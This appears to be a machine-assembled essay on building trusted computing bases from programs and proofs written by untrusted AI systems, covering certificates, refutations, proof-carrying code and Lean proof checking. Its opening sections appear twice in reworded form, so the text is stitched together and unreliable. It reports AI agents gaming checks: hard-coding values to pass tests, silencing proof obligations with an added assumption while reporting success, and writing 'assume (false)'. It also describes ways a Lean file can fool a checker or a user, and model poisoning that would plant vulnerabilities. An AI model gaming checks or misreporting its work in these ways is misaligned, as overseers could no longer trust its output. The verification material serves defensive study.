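# Building trusted computing bases from the programs and proofs of untrusted AI systems

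## What it means to trust a component

A trusted computing base is the set of all parts of a system whose failure would break the system's guarantees. In an ordinary computer, it includes the processor, the core of the operating system and the programs that decide who may read which file. A game is normally outside it, because the rule about who may read which file still holds if the game crashes or misbehaves. The idea comes from computer security, where the untrusted parts were mostly other people's programs. AI systems now raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they write programs and mathematical proofs faster than people can review them. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) noted that Google and Microsoft both say AI generates 25–30% of their new code. The question is whether anything these systems write can enter a trusted computing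 base, and on what grounds people could accept it.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1972 a planning study for the US Air Force by the firm James P. Anderson & Co. described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to access data. The study required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Nibaldi's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (1979), written at the research organisation MITRE, gave that name to all of an operating system's access control mechanisms and advised designers to keep out of it any operation not strictly related to security. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), usually known as the Orange Book, graded whole computer systems largely by how well their trusted computing base was built and documented. It called for a base as simple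 as its functions allow, designed so that elements outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection". It also warned that confidence in the base gets harder to justify as its code grows.

The boundary of the trusted computing base depends on the guarantee. The 1983 criteria call a system secure only with respect to a specific policy, and they put application software inside the base when the policy concerns things that only the application handles. The guarantee must therefore be stated before anyone can decide whether an AI-written sorting routine belongs in the base. If the guarantee is that clerks cannot read each other's files, the operating system can confine the routine, so the routine's errors do not affect the guarantee. But the routine is in the base if the system must pay the oldest invoice first, because a sorting error would break that guarantee.

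Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020) adopts the US National Security Agency's definitions, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an agency employee who sells secret key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. An AI system whose unreviewed code moves money at a bank is also trusted, regardless of what anyone at the bank thinks of it. The bank can redesign the system so that fewer failures can break the security policy, or it can look for evidence that the components it depends on are trustworthy. Most methods for handling AI output do some of both.

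### Three assumptions about the producer

The producer is the untrusted AI system that supplies a program, a proof or an answer. How good a check has to be depends on what we assume about the producer.

The mildest assumption is that the producer makes only honest mistakes. De Moura, the original developer of the proof assistant Lean (software for writing proofs that a machine checks), imagines an AI system rewriting a library that encrypts web traffic. The new version passes every test, but one of its branches unintentionally depends on bits of the secret key, so an attacker could learn something about the key by measuring running times. Such mistakes occur where the work is hard, regardless of where anyone will look for them, so even a check with gaps is worth having. Tests on random inputs catch some of the mistakes, a second reviewer catches others, and past performance is a fair guide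 to how many will be missed.

Past performance is a much worse guide if the producer seeks a passing verdict by any route. Training and instructions that reward a pass push the producer's output towards whatever the check accepts, including what it accepts wrongly. De Moura reports that a 100,000-line C compiler, which parallel AI agents wrote for Anthropic in two weeks, contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, cites a coding agent that silenced failing proof obligations by adding an assumption and still reported success, and a model that learned to write "assume (false)". That line makes a verification tool assume a falsehood, from which every statement follows, so every later check passes. A check on such a producer has to cover all inputs, because the producer can fit its output to a fixed set of tests. The producer must also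 be unable to alter the specification, the tests or the program that prints the verdict.

I think De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is consistent with Philipp's cases, despite the apparent conflict, if we distinguish the proof from the procedure for accepting it.

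## What it means to trust a component

A trusted computing base is the set of all parts of a system whose failure would break the system's guarantees. In an ordinary computer, it includes the processor, the core of the operating system and the programs that decide who may read which file. A game is normally outside it, because the game can crash or misbehave without changing who may read which file. The idea comes from computer security, where the untrusted parts were mostly other people's programs. AI systems now raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they write programs and mathematical proofs faster than people can review them. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, noted that Google and Microsoft both put the AI-generated share of their new code at 25–30%. The question is whether people can accept anything an AI system writes into a trusted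 computing base, and on what grounds.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1972 a planning study for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson & Co. described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data. The study required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that nothing can bypass it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Nibaldi's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (1979), a MITRE report, used the term "trusted computing base" for all of an operating system's access control mechanisms, and advised designers to keep out of it any operation not strictly related to security. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), usually known as the Orange Book, made the trusted computing base what evaluators examine when they grade a computer system. It called for a base as simple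 as its functions allow, designed so that the elements left out "need not be trusted to maintain protection". It also notes that confidence gets harder to justify as the amount of code in the base grows.

Which components belong to the trusted computing base depends on what the system guarantees. Under the 1983 criteria, a system is secure only with respect to a specific policy, and application software is inside the base when it enforces that policy. We therefore can't tell whether an AI-written sorting routine is in the base until we know the guarantee. If the system guarantees that clerks cannot read each other's files, the operating system can confine the routine so that its errors do not affect the guarantee. But the routine is in the base if the system guarantees that the oldest invoice gets paid first, because a sorting error could then cause a later invoice to be paid before it.

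A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Ross Anderson (2020) adopts these definitions from the US National Security Agency in *What Is Security Engineering?* and gives the example of an agency employee who sells secret key material to a foreign diplomat. That employee is trusted but not trustworthy. Similarly, an AI system whose unreviewed code moves money at a bank is trusted, even if nobody at the bank considers it trustworthy. The bank can restructure its software so that fewer failures can break its security policy, or it can look for evidence that the components it depends on are trustworthy.

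### Three assumptions about the producer

The producer is the untrusted AI system that supplies a program, a proof or an answer. How good a check has to be depends on what one assumes about the producer.

The mildest assumption is that the producer makes honest mistakes. De Moura, the original developer of the proof assistant Lean (software for writing proofs that a machine checks), imagines an AI system rewriting a library that encrypts web traffic. The new version passes every test, but one branch unintentionally depends on bits of the secret key, so an attacker who measures running times could learn something about the key. Such mistakes occur where the work is hard, regardless of where anyone will look for them, so even a check with gaps is worth having. Random tests catch some, a second reviewer catches others, and past performance is a fair guide to how many slip through.

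Past performance is a much worse guide when the producer will do whatever it takes to pass the check. Rewarding it for passing pushes its output towards whatever the check accepts, including output the check should reject. De Moura reports that a 100,000-line C compiler, which parallel AI agents wrote for Anthropic in two weeks, hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a coding agent that silenced failing proof obligations by adding an assumption and still reported success. It also cites a model that learned to write "assume (false)", which makes a verification tool take a falsehood as given, so that every statement then follows and every check passes. With such a producer, the check has to cover all inputs, because the producer can fit its output to a fixed set of tests. The specification, the tests and the program that prints the verdict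 also have to be out of the producer's reach.

De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". This is true of genuine proofs, since a proof that a program has some property covers every input. In Philipp's cases, the agents gamed the procedure for accepting a proof, getting it to accept something that proved nothing, so these cases aren't quite counterexamples. But someone who checks only whether a proof was accepted can still be misled.

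The harshest assumption is that the producer deliberately plants faults. De Moura describes how an outsider could cause this without any ill will in the AI system itself, by poisoning the training data or taking over the interface through which customers reach the model. Subtle vulnerabilities would then enter everything the model writes. Such an adversary can study the test suite and design faults to evade it. Unlike a producer that only wants to pass the check, a saboteur still has reason to add a hidden weakness once the code meets the specification, and will put it in something the specification leaves open, such as running time or the behaviour on inputs that it excludes. The check therefore has to rule out every harmful behaviour, including those that no honest programmer would think of.

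Redundancy also helps less against sabotage than against accident. Schneider (2007) points out in *Schneider on Security* that replicated computers tend to break down independently, but an attack that compromises one would probably compromise the others too. By the same reasoning, agreement among several copies of one AI model is weak evidence if somebody has tampered with the model.

Deliberate sabotage has the least evidence of the three in these works. De Moura argues for the threat by analogy with attacks on software suppliers, which are common and damaging, but gives no case of an AI system that planted a fault. Philipp does not assume targeted malice, but requires the design to withstand an agent that acts like an adversary rewarded for passing the checks. He admits that the tools protecting his specifications run under the agents' own operating-system account and would not stop an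 agent that set out to disable them. A defense against a producer that wants to pass may therefore not stop a saboteur. A designer need not decide which assumption is true, since a check that withstands sabotage also withstands cheating and carelessness, though it takes more work to build.

### Specification, proof, checker and soundness

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do or what a proof must show. For a sorting program, it has two clauses: the output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times. Without the second clause, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. Such omissions are harder to spot in longer specifications.

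A proof is a sequence of steps, each applying one of a fixed set of rules, that ends in the statement that the program meets its specification. It covers every input, whereas testing covers only some. A checker is a program that reads the proof, accepts it if every step applies its rule correctly, and rejects it otherwise. The result doesn't depend on how or why anyone found the steps.

Write *V*(*x*, *c*) for the checker's verdict on a claim *x* supported by evidence *c*. Two properties matter:

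- **Soundness:** for every *x* and every *c*, if *V*(*x*, *c*) = accept, then *x* is true.
- **Completeness:** for every true *x*, there is some *c* such that *V*(*x*, *c*) = accept.

The definition of soundness applies to every *c*, including evidence from a careful mathematician, from a program with a bug, and from a hostile system that has searched for a year for something that looks like a proof. The definition does not refer to the producer, so if a checker is sound, it makes no difference to the claim being checked which of the three assumptions about the producer holds.

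Soundness matters more than completeness. If a checker accepts a false claim, the error enters the trusted computing base and everything built on the claim inherits it. If it rejects a true one, the user goes without a good answer but is otherwise no worse off. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) calls a system "fail-secure" if the failure of an untrusted part may make it deny access it should have granted, but never grant access it should have denied. Philipp's design follows the same rule. A verdict of "not certified" carries no claim, and rejecting a correct certificate (evidence supplied with an answer so that a simple program can confirm it) "costs coverage, never soundness". In any case, full completeness is impossible for rich enough subjects. Gödel showed in 1931 that no sound and mechanically checkable proof system can prove all the truths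 of arithmetic.

This tolerance for wrong rejections has limits. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. Going without the answer must also be safe. If the rejected program fixes a hole that attackers are already using, the hole stays open. Lampson and colleagues note that their access control model is less useful for availability (keeping a service running), and they do not address it. A hostile producer can withhold good answers, and no checker can make it supply them.

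### The argument for moving trust

The case for letting untrusted AI output into a trusted computing base starts with how hard it is for people to write a program and its proof themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that people proved correct by hand "with gargantuan effort". They expect AI systems to do such work quickly and at scale.

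The next premise is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Lampson and colleagues relied on this long before AI systems wrote proofs. To justify an access decision, a computer may have to search databases and query distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can then confirm that the evidence it gathered suffices. Only that algorithm and the relevant encryption machinery and keys have to be in the trusted computing base, no matter how the search might fail.

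Some answers are harder to check. Philipp gives the example of a solver, a program that searches automatically for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver finds such values, anyone can substitute them and see that they work. If it reports that none exist, which in a security analysis may mean that no attack is possible, there are no values to check. The premise holds for such answers only if the solver also supplies a certificate. For many questions people would like to ask an AI system, nobody knows what a certificate would be.

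The argument also requires the checker to be small. Otherwise, people have only replaced one large program they cannot vouch for with another. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's proof-construction tools and mathematics library at millions of lines, and treats all of them as untrusted even though they are formal tools. Only the kernel, which decides whether a proof is valid, is trusted. De Moura puts a kernel of this kind at a few thousand lines. Logicians use the term "de Bruijn criterion" for the idea that a small independent program should be able to check a proof, however complicated the search that produced it.

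These premises imply that trust can move from the producer to the checker and the specification. In the strongest version of this claim, Tegmark and Omohundro say that people can validate a proof whatever the aims of the AI system that wrote it, and that even the most powerful system cannot prove a mathematical falsehood. This is true of a sound logic, but people run a program that implements the logic, and Philipp reports soundness defects in three existing proof checkers. A superhuman system could exploit such a defect to get a false statement accepted without proving it.

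Moving trust away from an AI system means placing it in other components. Philipp's design, which he calls "zero trust", still requires trust in the kernel of the proof assistant Isabelle, several compilers and translators, the programs that read input files and print verdicts, and the people who review the specifications. He does not consider attacks on the hardware or the operating system. Trusting these components is better than trusting the AI system, because people can examine most of them one by one and they do not change their behaviour to suit the examiner, but they amount to much more than a small checker.

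The conclusion also depends on three premises that the short version leaves out. The specification must express what people want, the mathematical description of a program must match the machine that runs it, and the guarantee must still hold when people freeze the output and build on it. Later sections cover these premises separately because each can fail in a different way.

| Premise | How it could fail | Where it is tested |
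|---|---|---|
| AI systems can find programs and proofs that people struggle to find | They succeed only on small or familiar tasks | AI-written programs with machine-checked proofs |
| Checking is easier than finding | The answer comes with nothing to inspect, or no certificate exists | Certificates that make an answer checkable; Interactive proofs and debate; Experiments with debate and AI critics |
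| The checker is small and sound | A proof exploits an error in the checker or in the way people run it | Checking a proof that may be written to deceive; Soundness bugs in proof checkers and solvers; Several checkers, and checkers that are themselves verified |
| The specification expresses what people want | The proof is valid and shows the wrong thing | Whether the right property was proved |
| The mathematical description matches the running system | The fault lies in a part that the proof took for granted | Bugs in software that has been verified |
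| The guarantee survives reuse | The surroundings change, or faults add up across many components | Reusing an accepted output as a fixed component |

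## Certificates that make an answer checkable

Early releases of LEDA, a library of algorithms, contained a program that tests whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program misclassified some planar graphs as non-planar. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes how LEDA's developers responded around 1995 by rewriting the library's algorithms so that each also returns evidence for its answer that a much simpler program can check.

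That evidence is called a certificate, or a witness. For an input *x*, the algorithm returns an answer *y* and a witness *w*, and the checker reads all three. If the checker accepts, *y* is a correct answer for *x*. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) points out that if the checker rejects, either the answer is wrong or the witness fails to prove it, and the user can't tell which. The guarantee covers only this input. A bug may still make the algorithm's next answer wrong, but that answer will need its own witness. The checker can be far simpler than the algorithm. For one of the more complex algorithms in LEDA, it fits on one page.

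*GraphTrials* (2024) requires that witnesses exist only for correct answers, and it lists two further conditions on a good witness. A checker must be able to test it within some time limit, and there must be a simple proof that an accepted witness implies a correct answer. Testing whether a graph is planar shows why the simple proof matters. The witness for "planar" is a drawing without crossings, and the witness for "non-planar" is a part of the graph that has the shape of one of two small networks. One network has five points all joined to one another, and the other has two groups of three points, with each point joined to every point in the other group. Any drawing of either network has a crossing, so any drawing of a graph that contains one does too. This is easy to prove and is all that soundness requires. The converse, that every non-planar graph contains one of the two networks, is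 harder to prove. Kuratowski proved it in 1930, and it is needed only for completeness, which means that an honest producer always has a witness to give.

### A refutation in two steps

Logical formulas have no theorem as convenient as Kuratowski's. A solution is its own certificate, because a checker can substitute its values into the formula. If the answer is "no solution exists", there are no values to substitute, and trying all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* true-or-false variables is impractical when *n* is large. That answer therefore needs a separate proof, called a refutation.

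Philipp gives a refutation small enough to follow by hand. It concerns two variables, *x* and *y*, and four clauses, each of which requires at least one of its two parts to be true:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not-*y*
3. not-*x* or *y*
4. not-*x* or not-*y*

The refutation adds two clauses to the list, each with a hint naming earlier clauses in the order the checker should look at them.

| New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
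|---|---|---|
| 5. *x* | 1, 2 | Suppose *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true. Clause 2 now has both parts false, which is a contradiction, so *x* must be true. |
| 6. (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces *x* to be true. Clause 3 then forces *y* to be true. Clause 4 now has both parts false. |

The empty clause has no parts, so no values can make it true. Since it follows from the original four clauses, no values satisfy all four. In the LRAT file format, with *x* as variable 1 and *y* as variable 2, the whole refutation is two lines, "5 1 0 1 2 0" and "6 0 5 3 4 0". Each line gives the new clause's number, the clause itself, a zero, the hint and a closing zero.

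*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, a format designed to be read by a very simple checker. An older format, DRAT, lists the new clauses without hints, so a DRAT checker must search for the clauses that force a value and may have to work through thousands of them in a single step. Making that search fast takes clever data structures, which enlarge the code that people have to trust. An LRAT checker only looks up the clauses listed in the hint. Each must either force one new value or, at the end of the hint, be false in all its parts. If a clause does neither, the checker rejects the proof without looking for another clause.

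Suppose a forger deletes clause 4 and still claims that no solution exists. The claim is false, because setting both variables to true satisfies the other three clauses. The forger can still derive clause 5, which follows from clauses 1 and 2. But the last step requires a clause that is false when *x* and *y* are both true, and none exists. If the forger offers clause 2, the checker finds that *x* already makes it true and rejects the step.

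Because wrong hints can only cause a rejection, the program that writes them does not have to be trusted. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues have the solver write DRAT, which is easier to produce, and a fast unverified program then adds the hints. A checker with a machine-checked soundness proof reads the result. They wrote one such checker in Coq (a proof assistant since renamed Rocq) and one in another system, ACL2. The Coq theorem establishes soundness as defined in the previous section. For every formula and every input supplied as a refutation, if the checker returns "true", the formula has no solution.

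LRAT also allows a step to add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones. The checker must then confirm that if the formula had a solution before the step, it still has one afterwards. The step may remove some solutions, but a contradiction reached later still shows that the original formula had none. Modern solvers rely on this kind of reasoning.

### Proof-carrying code

A refutation is about a formula, but people usually want to know something about a program. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee worked out how a program could carry its own certificate. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), they considered an operating system that runs code from an untrusted application inside its own memory, where one bad write could corrupt anything. The operating system could interpret the code and check every access, which is slow, or it could accept only code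 with a trusted signature. But a signature only identifies who made the code, and Necula noted in *Proof-Carrying Code* that even trusted people make errors and sometimes act maliciously. Proof-carrying code instead requires the producer to prove that the code is safe.

The consumer (here the operating system) first publishes a safety policy. In Necula and Lee's example, the operating system keeps a table in which each entry is an 8-byte tag followed by an 8-byte data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The system guarantees that the program starts with the address of the tag, *a*, in a particular register. Formally, a proof that the program is safe may assume that *a* is a valid 64-bit number, that *a* and *a* + 8 are readable, and that *a* + 8 is writable if the word at *a* is not zero. The policy also fixes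 the rules of logic and arithmetic that the proof may use.

The next step turns the program into a formula, its verification condition. A simple procedure works backwards from the last instruction. For each instruction that reads memory, it adds the requirement that the address be readable, for each write it requires that the address be writable, and for each branch it separates the two cases. Necula and Lee wrote a program of seven instructions that adds one to the data word if the tag permits. Its verification condition requires that, whenever the system's promises hold:

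- *a* + 8 is readable;
- (*a* + 8) − 8 is readable;
- if the word at (*a* + 8) − 8 is not zero, then *a* + 8 is writable.

The odd expression (*a* + 8) − 8 appears because the program reaches the tag indirectly. The program was written this way to show that hand-optimised code is no obstacle.

The producer then proves the verification condition. Most of the condition restates the promises, but the proof has to show that (*a* + 8) − 8 equals *a*. Because machine registers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, this equality holds only if *a* is a valid register value, which the system has promised. The producer ships the program and the proof together.

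Before running anything, the consumer recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the proof proves that exact formula. Suppose an attacker removes the branch that skips the write when the tag is zero. The recomputed condition now requires *a* + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. The system does not guarantee this, so no proof exists. If an attacker changes both the code and the proof so that the check still passes, the changed program is also safe. After one successful check, the program can run any number of times with no further checks.

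Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The filters had 8 to 47 instructions. Finding a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds with what they called a toy prover, and checking one took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C code. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent filters in the usual interpreted language, because all the checking had happened in advance.

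These filters contained no loops. For a program with loops, Necula requires each loop to have an invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches a given point in the loop. To prove the verification condition, the producer must show that the invariant holds on entry, still holds after each pass and implies the required result at the end. A false invariant makes the condition unprovable, so an untrusted producer can supply the invariants too. Finding invariants is the hard part, and Necula doubted that his method would scale to programs of realistic size. He was more hopeful about compilers that write proofs as they translate code.

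A passing check shows only that the program obeys the policy. A packet filter that discards every message the user wanted would pass, since it never touches forbidden memory. The consumer still relies on the policy, the logic and the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a later system in which these parts total fewer than 2,700 lines of code. The rules of arithmetic in the logic need particular care, because one false rule could make unsafe programs provable. In the 1996 experiments, the programmer added new arithmetic facts to the prover whenever it got stuck, and Necula admits that he chose the rules somewhat haphazardly. This was reasonable when the same researchers were both producer and consumer. With an AI system as the producer, the consumer would have to control which rules are allowed.

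### How a proof assistant accepts a proof from anyone

A mathematical proof is a certificate of a kind, but experts may need months to check a long one. Barendregt and Wiedijk recall in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that Andrew Wiles found an error in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that twelve specialist referees checked the corrected version. Most mathematicians accept the theorem because they trust those referees. When a proof is written for a proof assistant, the assistant's kernel checks it instead.

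People and AI systems usually write a proof as a script of high-level commands, called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", rather than in the form the kernel reads. Each tactic is a program that may search for a long time, try wrong paths or contain bugs. In the Rocq Prover, a proof assistant, tactics gradually build a proof term, and the kernel checks only the finished term.

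A proof term is an expression in a small programming language in which every statement is a type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair made of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A function that takes a pair (*a*, *b*) and returns (*b*, *a*) therefore proves that "A and B" implies "B and A". The kernel works out the function's type and compares it with the theorem. If an AI system submits a function that returns (*a*, *b*) unchanged, the kernel rejects it because its type is "A and B implies A and B", which isn't the theorem.

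The comparison works only if the producer cannot choose the theorem to compare against. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a small proof assistant in which the program that opens the proof session keeps the original goal and checks the finished term against it. A faulty tactic therefore can't produce a success message by proving something easier.

A proof assistant that stores proof terms in full can satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, because an independent program can check them later. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022), a long-time developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, writes that the criterion's main attraction is that somebody who completely distrusts the proof can write the checker. That person has to trust only the new checker and the logic. Lean can export its proofs for this purpose, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes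 writing a checker for them as more than an afternoon's work but within the reach of amateurs.

The other classical design stores no proofs. Robin Milner built a proof checker called LCF at Stanford in 1972, on a machine with little more than a megabyte of memory, which the proofs kept filling. He designed its successor to carry out each step of a proof but store only the resulting theorem. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the rest.

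If the steps are gone, something else must prevent a program from declaring a false statement a theorem. Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language ML. The only ways to create a theorem are to take an axiom or to apply one of the kernel's rules to existing theorems. One rule, for example, takes the theorems "P implies Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q", or an error if the two don't match. Tactics are ordinary ML programs that call these rules, and ML rejects any program that tries to make a theorem in another way. A badly written tactic may therefore run forever or prove something useless, but it can't produce a false theorem. According to the 1979 preface to the system's manual, this holds "whatever complex procedures are defined" (quoted in Paulson 2012, *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*).

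Isabelle still follows Milner's LCF design. In *Why don't you use dependent types?*, Paulson (2025) calls stored proofs unnecessary and "a huge waste of space", but he concedes that an LCF system leaves nothing for an outsider to check, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel. This matters more when the producer is untrusted, because the producer's commands run next to the kernel, which depends on ML's type rules for protection. A stored proof is only data, so the user can check it on another computer that has never run any of the producer's code. Paulson thinks that designing a proof assistant to withstand deliberate fraud "smacks of paranoia". His example of such fraud is a contractor who hides cut corners in a verified operating system, which is close to the harshest of the three assumptions about an AI producer.

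### Certificates and NP

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, uses certificates to define one of its central classes, NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if there are a checker *V* and a polynomial *p* (such as *n*² or *n*³) such that, for every input *x* of length *n*, the correct answer is "yes" exactly when *V*(*x*, *c*) accepts for some certificate *c* of length at most *p*(*n*). *V* must also always finish within polynomial time. This definition requires soundness and completeness, and it limits both the certificate's length and the checker's running time. "Does this formula have a solution?" is in NP because a solution is no longer than the formula and is quick to test.

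The definition sets no limit on the time it takes to find *c*. Nobody knows a fast method that finds solutions for all formulas, and most researchers believe there isn't one. An untrusted producer is therefore most useful on questions in NP, where it can search for a year by any method and the user can still check the result quickly.

The question "Does this formula have no solution?" belongs to co-NP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in 1979 that NP and co-NP are the same class exactly when some proof system has a polynomial-length refutation of every unsolvable formula. Most complexity theorists expect that no such system exists. If they are right, then in any given proof system the shortest refutations of some formulas are too long for any AI system to write down, however capable it is. This result concerns the worst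 formulas, and those that engineers meet often have refutations short enough that solver competitions require them.

### Certificates that are too large

The length of a refutation also depends on the rules of the proof system. The standard example is the false claim that *n* + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only *n* holes. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that refuting this claim takes exponentially many steps in resolution, the basic method of combining two clauses into a third. A proof system that can add inequalities needs very few. Every pigeon is in at least one hole, so summing over the pigeons gives at least *n* + 1 placements. Every hole holds at most one pigeon, so summing over the holes gives at most *n*, which is a contradiction.

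*PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) brings proofs of this arithmetical kind into Lean. The test problems are to find the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined. When Szeider turned each step of the solver's proof into a Lean proof term, a graph with 29 points took 20 seconds, and every graph with 37 or more points exceeded the one-minute limit. He then wrote a checker as a program inside Lean and proved once that whatever it accepts is true. Lean runs the program and obtains the theorem from its result, without building a term for every step. This method, called reflection, took 200 seconds on a graph with 101 points, whose proof had about 63,000 lines. But the user must also trust the compiler that turns the checker into machine code.

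Szeider's measurements also show that checking a proof isn't always faster than finding it. For the graph with 101 points, the solver found the proof in 29 seconds, and the check took about seven times as long. Faster checkers exist, and this one wasn't built mainly for speed. But a certificate lets people trust a simple program in place of a complicated one, and that may be worthwhile even if the simple program is slower.

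When a proof is too large to check in one run, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues split it into parts and check them in parallel. Each part starts from the formula that the previous part should produce. The checker confirms the steps within each part, then confirms that each part's result implies the starting formula of the next. Without this second check, a forger could insert a false clause between parts.

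### Claims that an answer is the best

A solution alone also can't show that it is optimal. A delivery company can check that a route visits every customer, but the route doesn't show that no shorter one exists. A claim of optimality therefore needs two certificates, the solution itself and a proof that no better solution exists.

One of Szeider's smaller examples is the problem of sorting the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit into two groups so that neither group contains two numbers together with their sum, where a number may also be added to itself. The highest possible limit is 4. The groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} show that 4 is possible. A limit of 5 is impossible. If 1 is in the first group, then 2 must be in the second, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be in the first, because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 5 must be in the second, because 1 + 4 = 5. That leaves 3, which can't be in the first group,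 because 1 + 3 = 4, or in the second, because 2 + 3 = 5.

Proving optimality therefore needs no new kind of certificate, but the second half of the proof is a refutation, which can be as long as any other. Philipp's AI-built checkers accept optimality certificates from one widely used solver. If the refutation is too long to produce or check, the user can still accept the first half, the solution itself. The delivery company then has a route that certainly works, but knows only that this route is at least as good as the others it has tried.

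### Questions with no known short certificate

Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If they are, the relabelling is a short certificate. If they aren't, an easily checked difference, such as a different number of lines, often proves it. But nobody knows a form of short certificate that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) provides rules for proving that two graphs are or aren't isomorphic, and a program that checks the proofs. The system leaves some complex computations to the checker to keep the proofs smaller and easier to produce, so its users have more code to trust.

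Other questions seem to lie outside NP. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game. The obvious certificate is a complete plan with a reply to every possible move by the opponent, and its size grows exponentially with the length of the game. For such questions, a checker may have to question the producer instead of reading a finished certificate, which is the idea behind interactive proofs and debate.

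## Checking a proof that may be written to deceive

A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, but an AI system submits a source file, which Lean must turn into a statement and a proof term before the kernel can check anything. Often the person who asked for the proof sees only that the file compiled.

Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove the theorem the user wanted, because a Lean file is also a program. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, or declare an axiom that implies the theorem. An author can also redefine a symbol so that the statement looks like the one the user wanted but means something easier to prove, or write code that runs while Lean processes the file and adds a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel.

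The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer. It counts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious and describes four increasingly strict levels of checking.

### Check marks, axioms and stored proofs

Lean users normally rely on the blue double check mark that the editor shows beside a theorem. It means that Lean could interpret the statement and the kernel accepted a proof of it. Building the file without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. The check mark rules out an unfinished proof of that theorem and accidental bugs in tactics. But Lean interprets the statement using whatever notation and definitions the file and its imports contain, and the proof may use any axiom declared there. A theorem still gets the check mark if it depends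 on a lemma whose proof is "sorry".

The second level is to list the axioms on which the theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. Lean has a command for this, and the list should contain at most three names:

- **propext:** two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Classical.choice:** if a type has at least one element, one can pick an element from it. Together with the other two axioms, this implies that every statement is either true or false.
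- **Quot.sound:** if one builds a new type by treating related objects as the same, then related objects are equal in that type.

Most mathematicians accept these principles without comment. A gap anywhere in the chain of lemmas appears in the list as "sorryAx". Any other name means the theorem holds only if some further assumption does. In Lean, the list would expose an added assumption like the one in Philipp's coding-agent case. But it doesn't reveal a changed definition, and the command that prints it runs in the same session as the producer's code. *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) mentions an exploit that made the command report no axioms for a proof that used some.

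For the third level, the user runs a separate program, lean4checker. Lean stores the results of a build in binary files, and lean4checker reads these files and sends the proofs through the kernel again. This catches theorems that the producer's code added without a kernel check. It also catches errors in how Lean tracks what the kernel has approved, for instance when it processes several proofs in parallel.

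lean4checker runs after the build, and code in the proof file can do anything on the computer during the build. If that code has compromised the machine, a later check on the same machine provides little assurance. lean4checker also assumes that the binary files are well formed, and it can't check whether the theorem proved is the one the user wanted. The Lean Language Reference recommends it as a routine deterrent against simple attacks.

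### Native evaluation and a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Some additional axioms come from honest authors who want to save time. Many proofs include a long calculation, which the kernel can do only slowly, by unfolding definitions step by step. With native evaluation, Lean instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and assumes that the result is correct. The compiler then becomes part of the trusted computing base, as it did with Szeider's fast checker.

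Native evaluation also requires trusting code other than the compiler. Library authors can attach a faster replacement to a definition, so that compiled programs run the replacement while proofs refer to the definition, and nobody has to prove that the two agree. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that users were therefore trusting an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler. The Lean Language Reference is less critical of specific tactics that use native evaluation in a fixed way, such as bv_decide, which gets a certificate from a solver and runs a compiled checker on it.

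Up to Lean 4.28, every proof of this kind listed the same general axiom, "Lean.trustCompiler". Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded each computed result as a separate axiom, whose name shows where in the proof the calculation took place (Breitner 2026, *Heads up*).

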